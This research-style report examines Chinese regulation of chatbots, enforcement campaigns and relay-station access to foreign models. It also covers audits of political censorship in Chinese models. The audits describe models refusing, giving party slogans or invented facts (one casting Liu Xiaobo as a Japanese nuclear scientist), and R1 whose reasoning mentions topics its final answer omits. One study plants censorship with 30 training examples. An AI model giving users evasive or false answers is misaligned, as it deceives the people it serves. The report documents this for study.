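# Does generative AI threaten or strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's information control?

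## How the party controls information and what it requires of chatbots

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Chatbots, its best-known form, are built on large language models, which are AI systems that learn to write from very large amounts of text. In this report, information control means the Chinese Communist Party's long-standing practice of removing content, blocking foreign sites, promoting its own message and watching what people say. Some analysts consider generative AI a risk to the party because a chatbot can compose a sentence about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown that no censor has ever seen. Others expect the party to gain more than it loses, because the same technology can read, sort and write text for censors and propagandists far more cheaply than people can. The rules China has written for chatbots since 2023 are the party's attempt to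 keep those benefits and contain the risk.

### Censorship through companies

The Chinese state leaves most of the deletion of online content to companies. Pan and Xu describe this system of delegated censorship in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Companies must monitor and remove content on their own platforms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down.

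In a 2025 campaign, for example, the CAC made demands of AI companies, which did the engineering and paid for it. According to the CAC's public account, quoted by Pan and Xu, the model developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for the data it collected from the web. The software company 360 improved its semantic recognition models, which filter passages by meaning, so that they blocked politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately.

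Chatbots strain this arrangement because they write each answer when the user asks, often in different words each time. A platform can delete a social media post and search for copies, and a search engine can drop a page from its results, but with a chatbot there is nothing to delete until the user is already reading the answer. The company has to act earlier, by filtering the training text or training the model to avoid certain answers, or in real time, by screening the question as it arrives and the answer as it appears. Lists of banned words catch only crude cases, because a user can refer to a forbidden event by its date, by a nickname or inside a hypothetical story. Only a filter that works on meaning has much chance of catching such references.

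However, a stray chatbot answer, such as one about Taiwan, threatens the party's control less than a viral post does. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, points out that a chatbot speaks to one user at a time, while a viral post reaches a crowd. Carnegie suggests that officials may have recognized this and eased the rules slightly as a result.

### The danger as officials describe it

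Party texts place the problem under "ideological security", the protection of the party's doctrine and its right to rule against competing ideas. The main legal text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 reserves the heaviest duties for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase covers software that could change what many people think or help them act together. A tool that a factory uses to read its maintenance logs would be unlikely to qualify.

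By 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, was describing another danger. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates an article by the minister, Chen Yixin. Cowhig's introduction summarizes the worry that AI networks could produce "persuasive, differentiated and apparently human discourse" cheaply enough to do it on an industrial scale, which could threaten the party's leadership and the socialist system. This danger comes from large numbers of fake speakers, possibly directed from abroad, so even a perfectly obedient domestic chatbot would do nothing to stop it. Chen's article still treats AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline, and does not call for slowing its development.

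### From the April draft to the July rules

The same tension between growth and control shaped the Interim Measures. The CAC published a first draft in April 2023, five months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT and Chinese leaders saw that their own industry was behind. The draft would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, a standard that the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible. Language models routinely make factual errors, so a company could have broken the rule if its chatbot got a single date wrong.

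The draft met what Carnegie describes as unprecedented pushback from China's AI policy community. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Large technology companies lobbied more quietly, especially Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared. The weak economy helped their case. Growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, used the party's own language to argue for leniency, titling an analysis of the rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

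The final text adopted many of the suggestions. The draft had required providers to guarantee the quality of their training data, an unworkable standard of accuracy, but under the final text they must only take effective measures to improve that quality. The final text also exempts organizations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed second after the CAC, and the order of signatures is a rough guide to influence in Chinese government. The political content rules remained, including the ban on subversive content.

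### What a company must do before launch

Under the Interim Measures, as Pan and Xu summarize them, a company must ensure its training data is lawful, prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining the model, pass a security assessment, and register its algorithm with the CAC. These duties include little detail on how clean the data and outputs must be. The numerical thresholds come from Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services (TC260-003), published in February 2024 by TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. It keeps the method of checking samples against pass rates. The figures below come from the 2024 document.

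Before collecting training data from a source, the company must sample it, and it can't use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. It must sample the data again after collection and keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates core socialist values.

Next, the company must write its own test questions. It needs one bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, a second of at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and a third of at least 500 questions it should answer. The third bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by training its model to refuse every question about China.

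The security assessment then applies these pass marks:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | at least 98% acceptable | 2 in every 100 |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable | 100 |
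| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused | 15 refused |

In the third row, at least 90 percent of 1,000 sampled answers must be acceptable, so a model can give up to 100 bad answers and still pass. Because this is a sample, chance has a small effect on results near that limit. A model that gives bad answers to 8 percent of such questions in the long run would pass about 99 times in 100, while one with a 12 percent rate would pass about 3 times in 100.

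The standard allows for some forbidden answers getting through. It tolerates one bad answer in ten, but the test questions are chosen to provoke trouble, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. For the most sensitive questions, the refusal test is much stricter, which gives companies an obvious reason to build in the refusals that researchers have since measured.

Finally, the company files its assessment and documents with the cyberspace authorities, who can test the model themselves. According to Carnegie, specialized CAC teams have audited models, focusing strongly on whether they respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

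### How many services have passed

Figures for approved services are easy to misread because some cover a single year and others are running totals. According to Carnegie, companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, for a total of 302 by the end of that year. TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024) gives a consistent running total for August 2024, quoting a CAC vice minister who also reported 564 million registered users. By November 2025 the reported national total was 611. If the counts are comparable, companies added roughly 309 services in the first ten months or so of 2025, more than in the previous two years combined.

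TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026) counts 211 services on Shanghai's registration list in August 2026. This total covers only one city, so it cannot be used to update the national figure.

### Enforcement after launch

Supervision continues after approval. In April 2025 the CAC opened a campaign called "Clear and Bright: Rectifying the Abuse of AI Technology", during which BaiChuan and 360 changed their systems. The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that, by the CAC's count, the first phase dealt with more than 3,500 products, removed more than 960,000 items and closed over 3,700 accounts. Shanghai's regulator listed six types of violation, including tools that undress people in photographs, unauthorized cloning of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. TechNode's *Shanghai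 cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents were removed there. That is a very large share of the national count, probably because platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili have their headquarters in the city and answer to its regulator for users everywhere.

These totals cover more than political censorship. Much of the campaign targeted fraud, sexual images and missing labels, which regulators in many countries also pursue, and the CAC did not publish a separate figure for political material. The evidence of political censorship is in the descriptions of what individual companies had to change.

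A further campaign in 2026 was larger, at least by the CAC's count. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that more than 5.61 million items were removed and action was taken against over 49,000 accounts. It also reported that the companies behind four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, had tightened their review of training data and output. Authorities in Beijing told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material, the same problem that reworded questions pose. Doubao and Qwen withdrew their personalized AI agents on July 15, 2026. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, noted that separate interim rules on human-like AI services took effect that day.

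### Keeping foreign chatbots out

These controls would achieve little if people in China could easily use foreign chatbots. Pan and Xu report that China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before the CAC published its draft rules. In the first half of 2024, the CAC and local authorities punished several website operators for offering unauthorized access to it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access ChatGPT mainland*. American companies also restrict access. OpenAI started blocking access to its programming interface from unsupported territories, including mainland China, on July 9, 2024, and Anthropic does not officially serve the mainland.

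A gray market of resellers, known as "AI relay stations", fills the gap. According to China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), they register or buy foreign accounts in bulk, pool them behind a server outside China and sell access to domestic customers at a fraction of the official price. One operator put the starting cost at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, or a few hundred dollars.

On June 8, 2026, the Ministry of State Security warned the public about relay services for foreign AI models. CCTV News (央视新闻), in *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026), lists the risks the ministry named: stolen or resold user data, weak models passed off as strong ones, hidden malicious code, and secrets leaving the country. The list does not include uncensored answers. The ministry may have left them out to be tactful, but the omission also fits what customers want from the services. Jiang (2026), in *China warns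 of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, describes developers who want American models because they write better code. Targeting these developers would be awkward for a government that wants its software industry to catch up.

The police were already making arrests. China Newsweek reported that a Shanghai reseller had spent 37 days in criminal detention and expected a conviction, and that other operators shut down their sites when the news spread. A defense lawyer told the magazine that getting around a foreign company's access controls could count as breaking into a computer system under Chinese criminal law, so prosecutors would not need to charge a speech offense.

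By August the pressure had shrunk the market, though nobody knows by how much. *AI中转站的生死一梦*, a contributed column in TMTPost (钛媒体), described police and cyberspace authorities stepping up action during 2026 and cited a rough trade estimate that 60 to 70 percent of the relay sites findable online had vanished within three months of May. The columnist added that no official body keeps count and that many sites return under a new address. Sellers remained in business. In October the Indian news agency IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relayed a new report that resale of access to Claude, Anthropic's model, had expanded rapidly.

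## Arguments that AI weakens or strengthens the party's control

Some Western analysts expect chatbots to loosen the party's hold on what people know, even though customers of China's relay stations seem to want American models mostly for writing code. Other analysts expect AI to tighten that hold. The two sides often address different questions, because controlling a chatbot's answers, building a good chatbot and governing well with its help are separate problems. The party could succeed at one while failing at another.

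### Chatbots as a breach

Ben Dubow argued in a 2023 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis that authoritarian governments depend on everyone hearing the same story. Search engines posed little threat because they returned predictable results that censors could block. Generative AI composes new accounts of events, which censors cannot list in advance. Dubow concluded that because people come to trust an assistant that helps with their daily work, they will listen when its answers accidentally reveal the truth about Tiananmen.

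Cameron Berg, who founded an AI research nonprofit, renewed the argument in a 2026 Wall Street Journal essay, "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism". The free-speech advocates Lukianoff and Thierer summarize his view this way: better AI systems encourage people to ask questions, test claims and notice contradictions, habits a censoring government dislikes. An excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Digital freedom* (2026) adds that China's older controls worked on shared channels such as websites and search results, whereas a chatbot's subversion "happens inside private conversations". Berg expects the strongest effect from uncensored American models running inside China, but the party can refuse to allow them.

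Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, treat the privacy of chatbot conversations as a reason for officials to worry less, since an unwanted answer reaches only one user. They also write that China appears increasingly confident that it can control what its models produce. For this they cite weaker evidence, a rise in registrations between 2023 and 2024, which could also mean that more companies applied.

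Although each chatbot answer reaches only one user, a popular chatbot is a single model answering millions of people, so a question that gets past the filters for one user will probably do so for others. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) reports that Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao passed 50 million daily users over the 2026 Lunar New Year. If one in 10,000 of them received the same forbidden answer, 5,000 people would read it in a day. However, none of them would know about the others, whereas readers of a post can see from its likes and comments that other people share their view, which helps people act together.

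A user who wants to spread a chatbot's answer has to send or post a screenshot on platforms that companies already censor. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), by the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law, gives an example of how far that censorship goes. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. When one WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality, the message disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Discussion of the subject still spiked on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it, so a shared chatbot answer might also spread for a while.

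Singer and Sheehan's point is less convincing if change is slow, because chatbots' private answers could leave many people quietly doubting the party without visible protest. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) notes that where discontent is strong and widespread, a small incident can set off general protests, as happened in Tunisia before the Arab Spring. Dubow's argument depends on something like this happening in China, but he offers no evidence that chatbots have changed anyone's mind there.

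Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who wrote a book on Chinese censorship, doubts that chatbots are especially hard to control. In a 2026 interview with Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, she compared today's few leading models to the few television channels that existed before cable. China can block ChatGPT and control the few domestic models that most people use instead. Jennifer Pan, co-author of the study of delegated censorship, pointed out in the same interview that Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain to remove political limits. Retraining takes skill and hardware, so for now this option is more useful to programmers than to ordinary users of phone apps.

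### Control as a handicap for Chinese AI

Even if the party can make chatbots obey, it may get worse AI as a result. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made this case in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* before the CAC softened its draft rules. They argued that developers understood little about how their models worked, so their methods of restricting answers were more like "sledgehammers than scalpels". Blocking a forbidden topic would also block harmless questions near it. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989. China had a long list of forbidden topics, including the health of the economy and the definition of democracy, and it could punish mistakes severely, so companies would restrict their chatbots heavily and make them less useful.

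The essay mainly argued that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead to China. Most of its other reasons for doubting Chinese AI were unrelated to censorship. Chinese researchers told the authors that their language models were at least two or three years behind. Chinese teams relied heavily on research published abroad. Of the Chinese models the authors studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese chips. Slow growth and heavy regulation were also pushing startups to move overseas.

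The forecast has not held up, because a model can evidently avoid discussing Tiananmen and still write good software. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that Singer and Sheehan place "squarely at the global frontier". A year later, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 56.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether AI agents can solve software problems through a command line. According to Remler, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 54 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65 percent.

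Censorship does cause smaller problems in ordinary tasks. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a family visit to the Great Wall when the answer mentioned Mao Zedong and the whole chat vanished, including the ticket information. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused or made mistakes when she used it to analyze Chinese legal documents. More seriously, the security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt contained politically sensitive topics. Pan says nobody knows how often politics disrupts ordinary tasks in this way.

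The argument about chips has held up better. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said in early 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening, and his company said it was pushing every chip to its limit just to serve users. Remler also reports that Chinese developers catch up partly by training on the outputs of American models, so some of the dependence that Toner and her co-authors described remains. If Chinese models still trail, a shortage of computing power is a more likely explanation than the content rules.

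The CAC dropped its strictest rules before they took effect, so DeepSeek's success does not prove that strict rules are harmless. Singer and Sheehan describe the standards that followed as highly burdensome but clearer for developers. They also argue that Chinese leaders have repeatedly loosened control when they felt technologically weak and tightened it when they felt strong, and warn that another tightening could constrain the innovation that produced DeepSeek. Some of the new pressure targets people rather than chatbot output. Provincial authorities reportedly screen DeepSeek's investors, and some of its employees have reportedly surrendered their passports.

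### Whether AI helps the center to know the country

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in The Atlantic in 2018 that AI favors tyranny. Twentieth-century dictatorships tried to concentrate all information and power in one place, which was a handicap because no central office could make sense of so much information. Machine learning can process far more, and mass surveillance can supply it with data on what everyone says and does. Harari concluded that the old handicap "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century". His 2024 book *Nexus* repeats the warning but adds that AI also endangers dictators, because they cannot use fear to stop a chatbot from producing dissenting views and could come to depend on an algorithm they do not understand.

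*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that a central computer is only as good as the data people put into it. Officials have a reason to falsify statistics that affect their careers. A model trained on those statistics reproduces the false figures, leaders act on its output, and their decisions shape the next round of data. People in an autocracy also have fewer ways to point out errors than people in a democracy, who can protest against a biased algorithm that harms them and sometimes get it changed. Farrell later described these claims as plausible but untested.

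Beijing is trying to rely less on its own officials for information. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations counts 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, and describes command centers that combine data from several provinces. These systems will make it harder for local officials to protect their careers by hiding a riot from the capital. This is a good answer to Farrell and his co-authors on false reporting of visible events, but cameras do not record what people think. In 2024 tens of thousands of students took up cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, and Weber writes that the authorities were shocked even though they had been watching for weeks.

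Officials can also tamper with automated systems. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) discusses the health codes that decided who could travel during the pandemic. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest. Anyone reading the data in Beijing would have seen a health risk rather than a banking scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that automation makes bad data more dangerous by making it look authoritative.

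Harari and his critics can both be right, because a state can control its citizens without governing them well. During the pandemic, digital codes helped the Chinese state restrict movement for nearly three years, but local officials enforced the rules so rigidly that protests broke out in several cities in November 2022. The state had misjudged how much people would tolerate, and Beijing abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. The police could still find protesters, and they detained or pressured some of them.

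AI surveillance also has limits when it searches for unknown opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a threat. A less sensitive system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more threats. They accept that AI is much better at finding a person the police already suspect. Pan adds that Chinese officials are willing to tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing one real opponent. She thinks the public may tolerate them too if they affect few people, but that this was no longer the case during the lockdowns.

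### The authoritarian data problem

Fear keeps people from writing posts that censorship models could learn from. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the authoritarian data problem. A censorship model learns from posts already labeled as sensitive or harmless. A company can keep the posts it deletes and train on them, but it can't train on posts that users were too afraid to write. As repression increases, the model has fewer examples of real dissent to learn from and gets worse at recognizing it. Its errors matter most in a political crisis, when people suddenly write what they had been holding back.

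Yang and Roberts had earlier shown that censorship changes what a model learns. For *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), they trained two sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as numbers based on the words that appear near it. They used Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, for one set and Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is uncensored and regularly blocked in China, for the other. The two sets linked democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives. The study did not test whether censorship makes a censor's own software less accurate.

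According to Farrell, Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using a real model from a Chinese social media company. Accuracy fell as repression increased, especially in political crises. Adding more data of the same kind brought only negligible improvement. Adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users improved accuracy significantly, because they contained dangerous language that people avoided on Weibo. The party can therefore use free speech abroad to improve its censorship.

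Law uses Yang's idea to argue that dissidents have some hope. People keep inventing puns and euphemisms that are new to the software, so censors still need human reviewers, who cost money. He cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. He suggests that the system could become overloaded in a crisis during an economic slump. But in his own account of the immortality joke, platforms quickly caught up with a subject nobody had expected.

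Law is more pessimistic than Yang about whether foreign data would help the censors. He writes that such data does not offset the bias, since the coded language of WeChat may never appear on Twitter. Yang's results suggest that it partly does. Both can be right if Twitter posts teach a model some of the missing language but not all of it. Yang himself writes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not be enough.

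Large language models may reduce the problem because developers train them on much more than Chinese social media. Remler reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highly on two Chinese tests of identifying text that breaks Chinese rules, and that DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher. He suspects that bias in Chinese-language data and in the tests helped GPT-4o. Its score also fits Yang's finding that training on uncensored text makes a model better at censorship. But a fixed test cannot measure how a model would handle slogans that people invent during a crisis, which is where Yang expects models to have trouble.

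Carnegie published Law's essay eight months after Singer and Sheehan's account of a confident Beijing. The *Journal of Democracy* published Weber on the growing reach of surveillance and, six months later, Anastasopoulos and Lian on its errors. An author's institution is therefore a poor guide to which side the author takes.

### Spreading AI to extend the party's reach

Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues that the party's eagerness to spread advanced AI at home and abroad is a sign that its controls are robust, because it tolerates no independent centers of power. Companies must register and test their public AI products, and a 2017 law requires them to assist intelligence work. If these controls hold, they apply to each new product, and Remler concludes that diffusion "extends the party's reach rather than diminishing it". At home, AI lets censors sort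 content faster than any human staff could. Abroad, Chinese services can expose users' data to Chinese intelligence and make the party's version of events the default answer.

The government's eagerness to spread AI is weak evidence that it is confident of controlling it, however. A government may also spread a technology it cannot fully control because it needs the economic growth. Singer and Sheehan describe a weak economy and local authorities that rushed to adopt DeepSeek partly to attract investment and look competent. Remler wrote *Red Lines* to warn American policymakers about threats to national security, and he recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. Someone writing with that aim will naturally look harder for ways AI could strengthen the party than for ways it could mislead or burden it.

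Remler agrees with Dubow that a language model can convey political ideas to its users. He writes that models encode values, and that leaving their development to foreigners or to Chinese actors outside the party "risks embedding dissent into China's technological infrastructure". In 2023 Chinese military commentators also warned that Western models could subtly influence their users. Remler and Dubow disagree about whether the party can decide which ideas its own models convey.

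Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for the party to extend its control abroad, since foreign users can retrain the model too. Remler replies that a downloaded copy of DeepSeek still carries party-aligned views, which is true if the user runs it unchanged. Chinese censorship can also affect foreign users who never use a Chinese product. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Yang and Roberts point out that developers in democracies also train on Chinese text, so censorship and propaganda in that text can shape their models' answers.

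## Tests of what chatbots say about Chinese politics

Remler and Dubow disagree about whether the party can decide what its own chatbots convey. Journalists were the first to test this. When they asked Baidu's Ernie Bot political questions in 2023, it refused to answer, changed the subject or made them restart the chat. Pan and Xu saw the same behavior in manual tests, where certain prompts brought up a suggestion to "change the topic and restart" and the earlier conversation then vanished from the chat history. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, later tested three leading Chinese chatbots. According to RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, none gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017.

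These tests clearly show that Chinese chatbots censor their answers. However, the tests used few questions and did not measure how often a foreign chatbot would also refuse to answer them.

### Refusals compared with American models

Pan and Xu made that comparison in a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026. They asked nine models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics. Each question asked the model to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organization. They took the subjects from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked every question in 100 separate conversations with each model, though they managed fewer with Ernie Bot.

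When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements such as the Tiananmen protests, then on Uyghurs and Tibetans, then on local protests. It seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies. Pan and Xu found a similar order in the other Chinese models.

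The gap may be partly unintentional, because Chinese models learn from Chinese text, and decades of censorship have removed many of these subjects from it. If that were the whole explanation, a model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

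Chinese companies might also have had weaker technology in general, or customers who wanted something different. To check this, Pan and Xu looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these far less often, so they could discuss politics when the subject was permitted. However, Pan and Xu confirmed their choice of subjects by searching for them on Baidu, a censored search engine. Chinese training text probably covers the same subjects well, so missing data on the more sensitive ones could produce the same pattern. The English-language results make missing data less likely, and deliberate restriction by the companies fits both results best.

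The timing of ChatGLM's release is weaker evidence. The version in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused least often of the four models, but its development at a university may explain its openness just as well.

### Wrong answers

Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. Ernie Bot also did much worse than GPT-3.5. Ranking the models by refusals alone would make DeepSeek look much less restrictive than BaiChuan, which refused most but was about as accurate as the American models.

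Some of these answers disputed the question, such as one Chinese model's reply that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others were evasive. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and described the government managing the internet "in accordance with the law". One model made up an identity for Liu Xiaobo, calling him "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology", even though the question had described him as a Nobel Peace Prize winner.

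Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether a company caused that error on purpose, because models also invent facts when their training data contains little about a subject, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. Either way, the user is worse off than with a refusal, which at least shows that something is missing.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Three of its four Chinese models date from 2023. Pan and Xu tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces for developers, rather than the apps most people use. The apps can delete a whole conversation, so the study may understate the censorship that ordinary users encounter.

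Whether a model answers at all seems to depend mostly on who made it, but the slant of its answer also depends heavily on the language of the question. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 prompts to ask American and Chinese models to write about 60 political issues. On issues related to China, the language of the prompt affected bias more than the model's country of origin did. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty, and 15 took measurably different positions in Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and has a stake in the subject, but the result agrees with the larger study.

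### Filters around the model and training inside it

A downloaded open-weight model runs without the company's filters but keeps the effects of its training. Two 2025 audits of DeepSeek-R1 help separate the effects of filtering from those of training.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's own online service. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each. The service blocked four with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned blank responses to another eight. Four blocks are weak evidence of a filter, and the blank responses could have had technical causes.

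R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Qiu and colleagues could compare the two. In 72 cases the reasoning used words from the topic but the final answer used none of them. This never happened with the 20 harmless topics they used as a baseline, but that is a small sample. Even if R1 dropped harmless topics as often as the others, a baseline of 20 would show no cases about one time in ten.

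In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the downloadable version of R1 and found that it censors heavily even when run outside DeepSeek's service. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and an AI model, removed those that American models flagged as harmful, and kept 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a standard answer favorable to China on 97.3 percent of these questions, and openly refused to answer the other 2.7 percent.

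Naseh and colleagues chose their 10,030 questions because they were censored, so the set can't be used to estimate a censorship rate. For a fairer estimate, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. On 86 of those subjects, R1 censored more than 90 percent of the questions. By contrast, Qiu and colleagues found blocked, blank or off-topic answers for only 13 percent of their topics, although both teams used the same archive. Much of the difference probably comes from how the teams defined censorship. A slogan about Taiwan being Chinese territory, for example, would pass a test for missing keywords because it contains the word "Taiwan".

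The result for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, has the same problem. Naseh and colleagues ran the downloaded version on all 10,030 questions and found only 13 clear refusals, most about Tiananmen. They did not measure how slanted the other answers were. Counting only refusals would have missed 97 percent of the censorship they found in R1. QwQ-32B may be more open, but the low number of refusals doesn't establish that. Alibaba's website was much stricter than the downloaded copy of the same model. This difference is better evidence of a filter outside the model than DeepSeek's four error messages are.

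Training a model to censor also appears to take few examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to the 1,000 examples they were using to train a small Alibaba model. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and the censorship spread to other political subjects, as Toner and her co-authors had predicted. It did little damage to the skills that customers pay for. The model scored 81 percent on a standard mathematics test, compared with 85 percent when trained without the censored answers, and its score on a science test rose slightly.

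### Retrained versions

Developers outside China have retrained open-weight Chinese models to answer freely. The American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 called R1-1776, which neither refused nor recited a standard answer to any of the 10,030 questions, but its answers were not always reliable. Naseh and colleagues had two AI models compare 600 of its answers with answers they had obtained from the original R1. One judge found the original more accurate in 58 percent of cases, and the other in 62.5 percent. R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen, for example. The size of the gap is uncertain because AI judges also make mistakes and Naseh and colleagues were testing their own method against Perplexity's model.

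Later reports differ on how thoroughly retraining works. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models "struggled to remove embedded information guidance". "Guidance" is the party's term for steering public opinion by shaping content as well as deleting it. Albergotti (2026) describes a more successful case in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. A DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a model that researchers had derived from it responded that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

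Both reports can be accurate, because a model's answers may acknowledge that the camps existed and still favor Beijing on subjects its new developers did not think to check. Retraining can therefore stop the refusals, but it does not guarantee a neutral model.

### Slant in newer models

In June 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined results from SpeechMap, a nonprofit. SpeechMap had put 50 sensitive questions to several Chinese models and used another AI model to grade the answers. In Chinese, DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 gave complete answers to 52 percent of the questions, and the first R1, released in January 2025, to 30 percent. R1-0528, an update released that May, answered one of the 50 completely and evaded most of the others, often with party slogans.

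In this case, slogans mostly replaced real answers, not refusals. The China Media Project suggests that DeepSeek's success brought political attention. The company's founder met Premier Li Qiang in January and attended a symposium with Xi in February, and by the end of that month 72 local governments were adapting its model. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but no one has published an order for DeepSeek to tighten its answers.

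The US government measures slant more directly. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asks models about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and counts how many party talking points their answers match. CAISI runs the downloaded models on its own computers, so the scores reflect the models' training rather than a company's filter. In September 2025 it concluded that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents this finding alongside a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, was not neutral.

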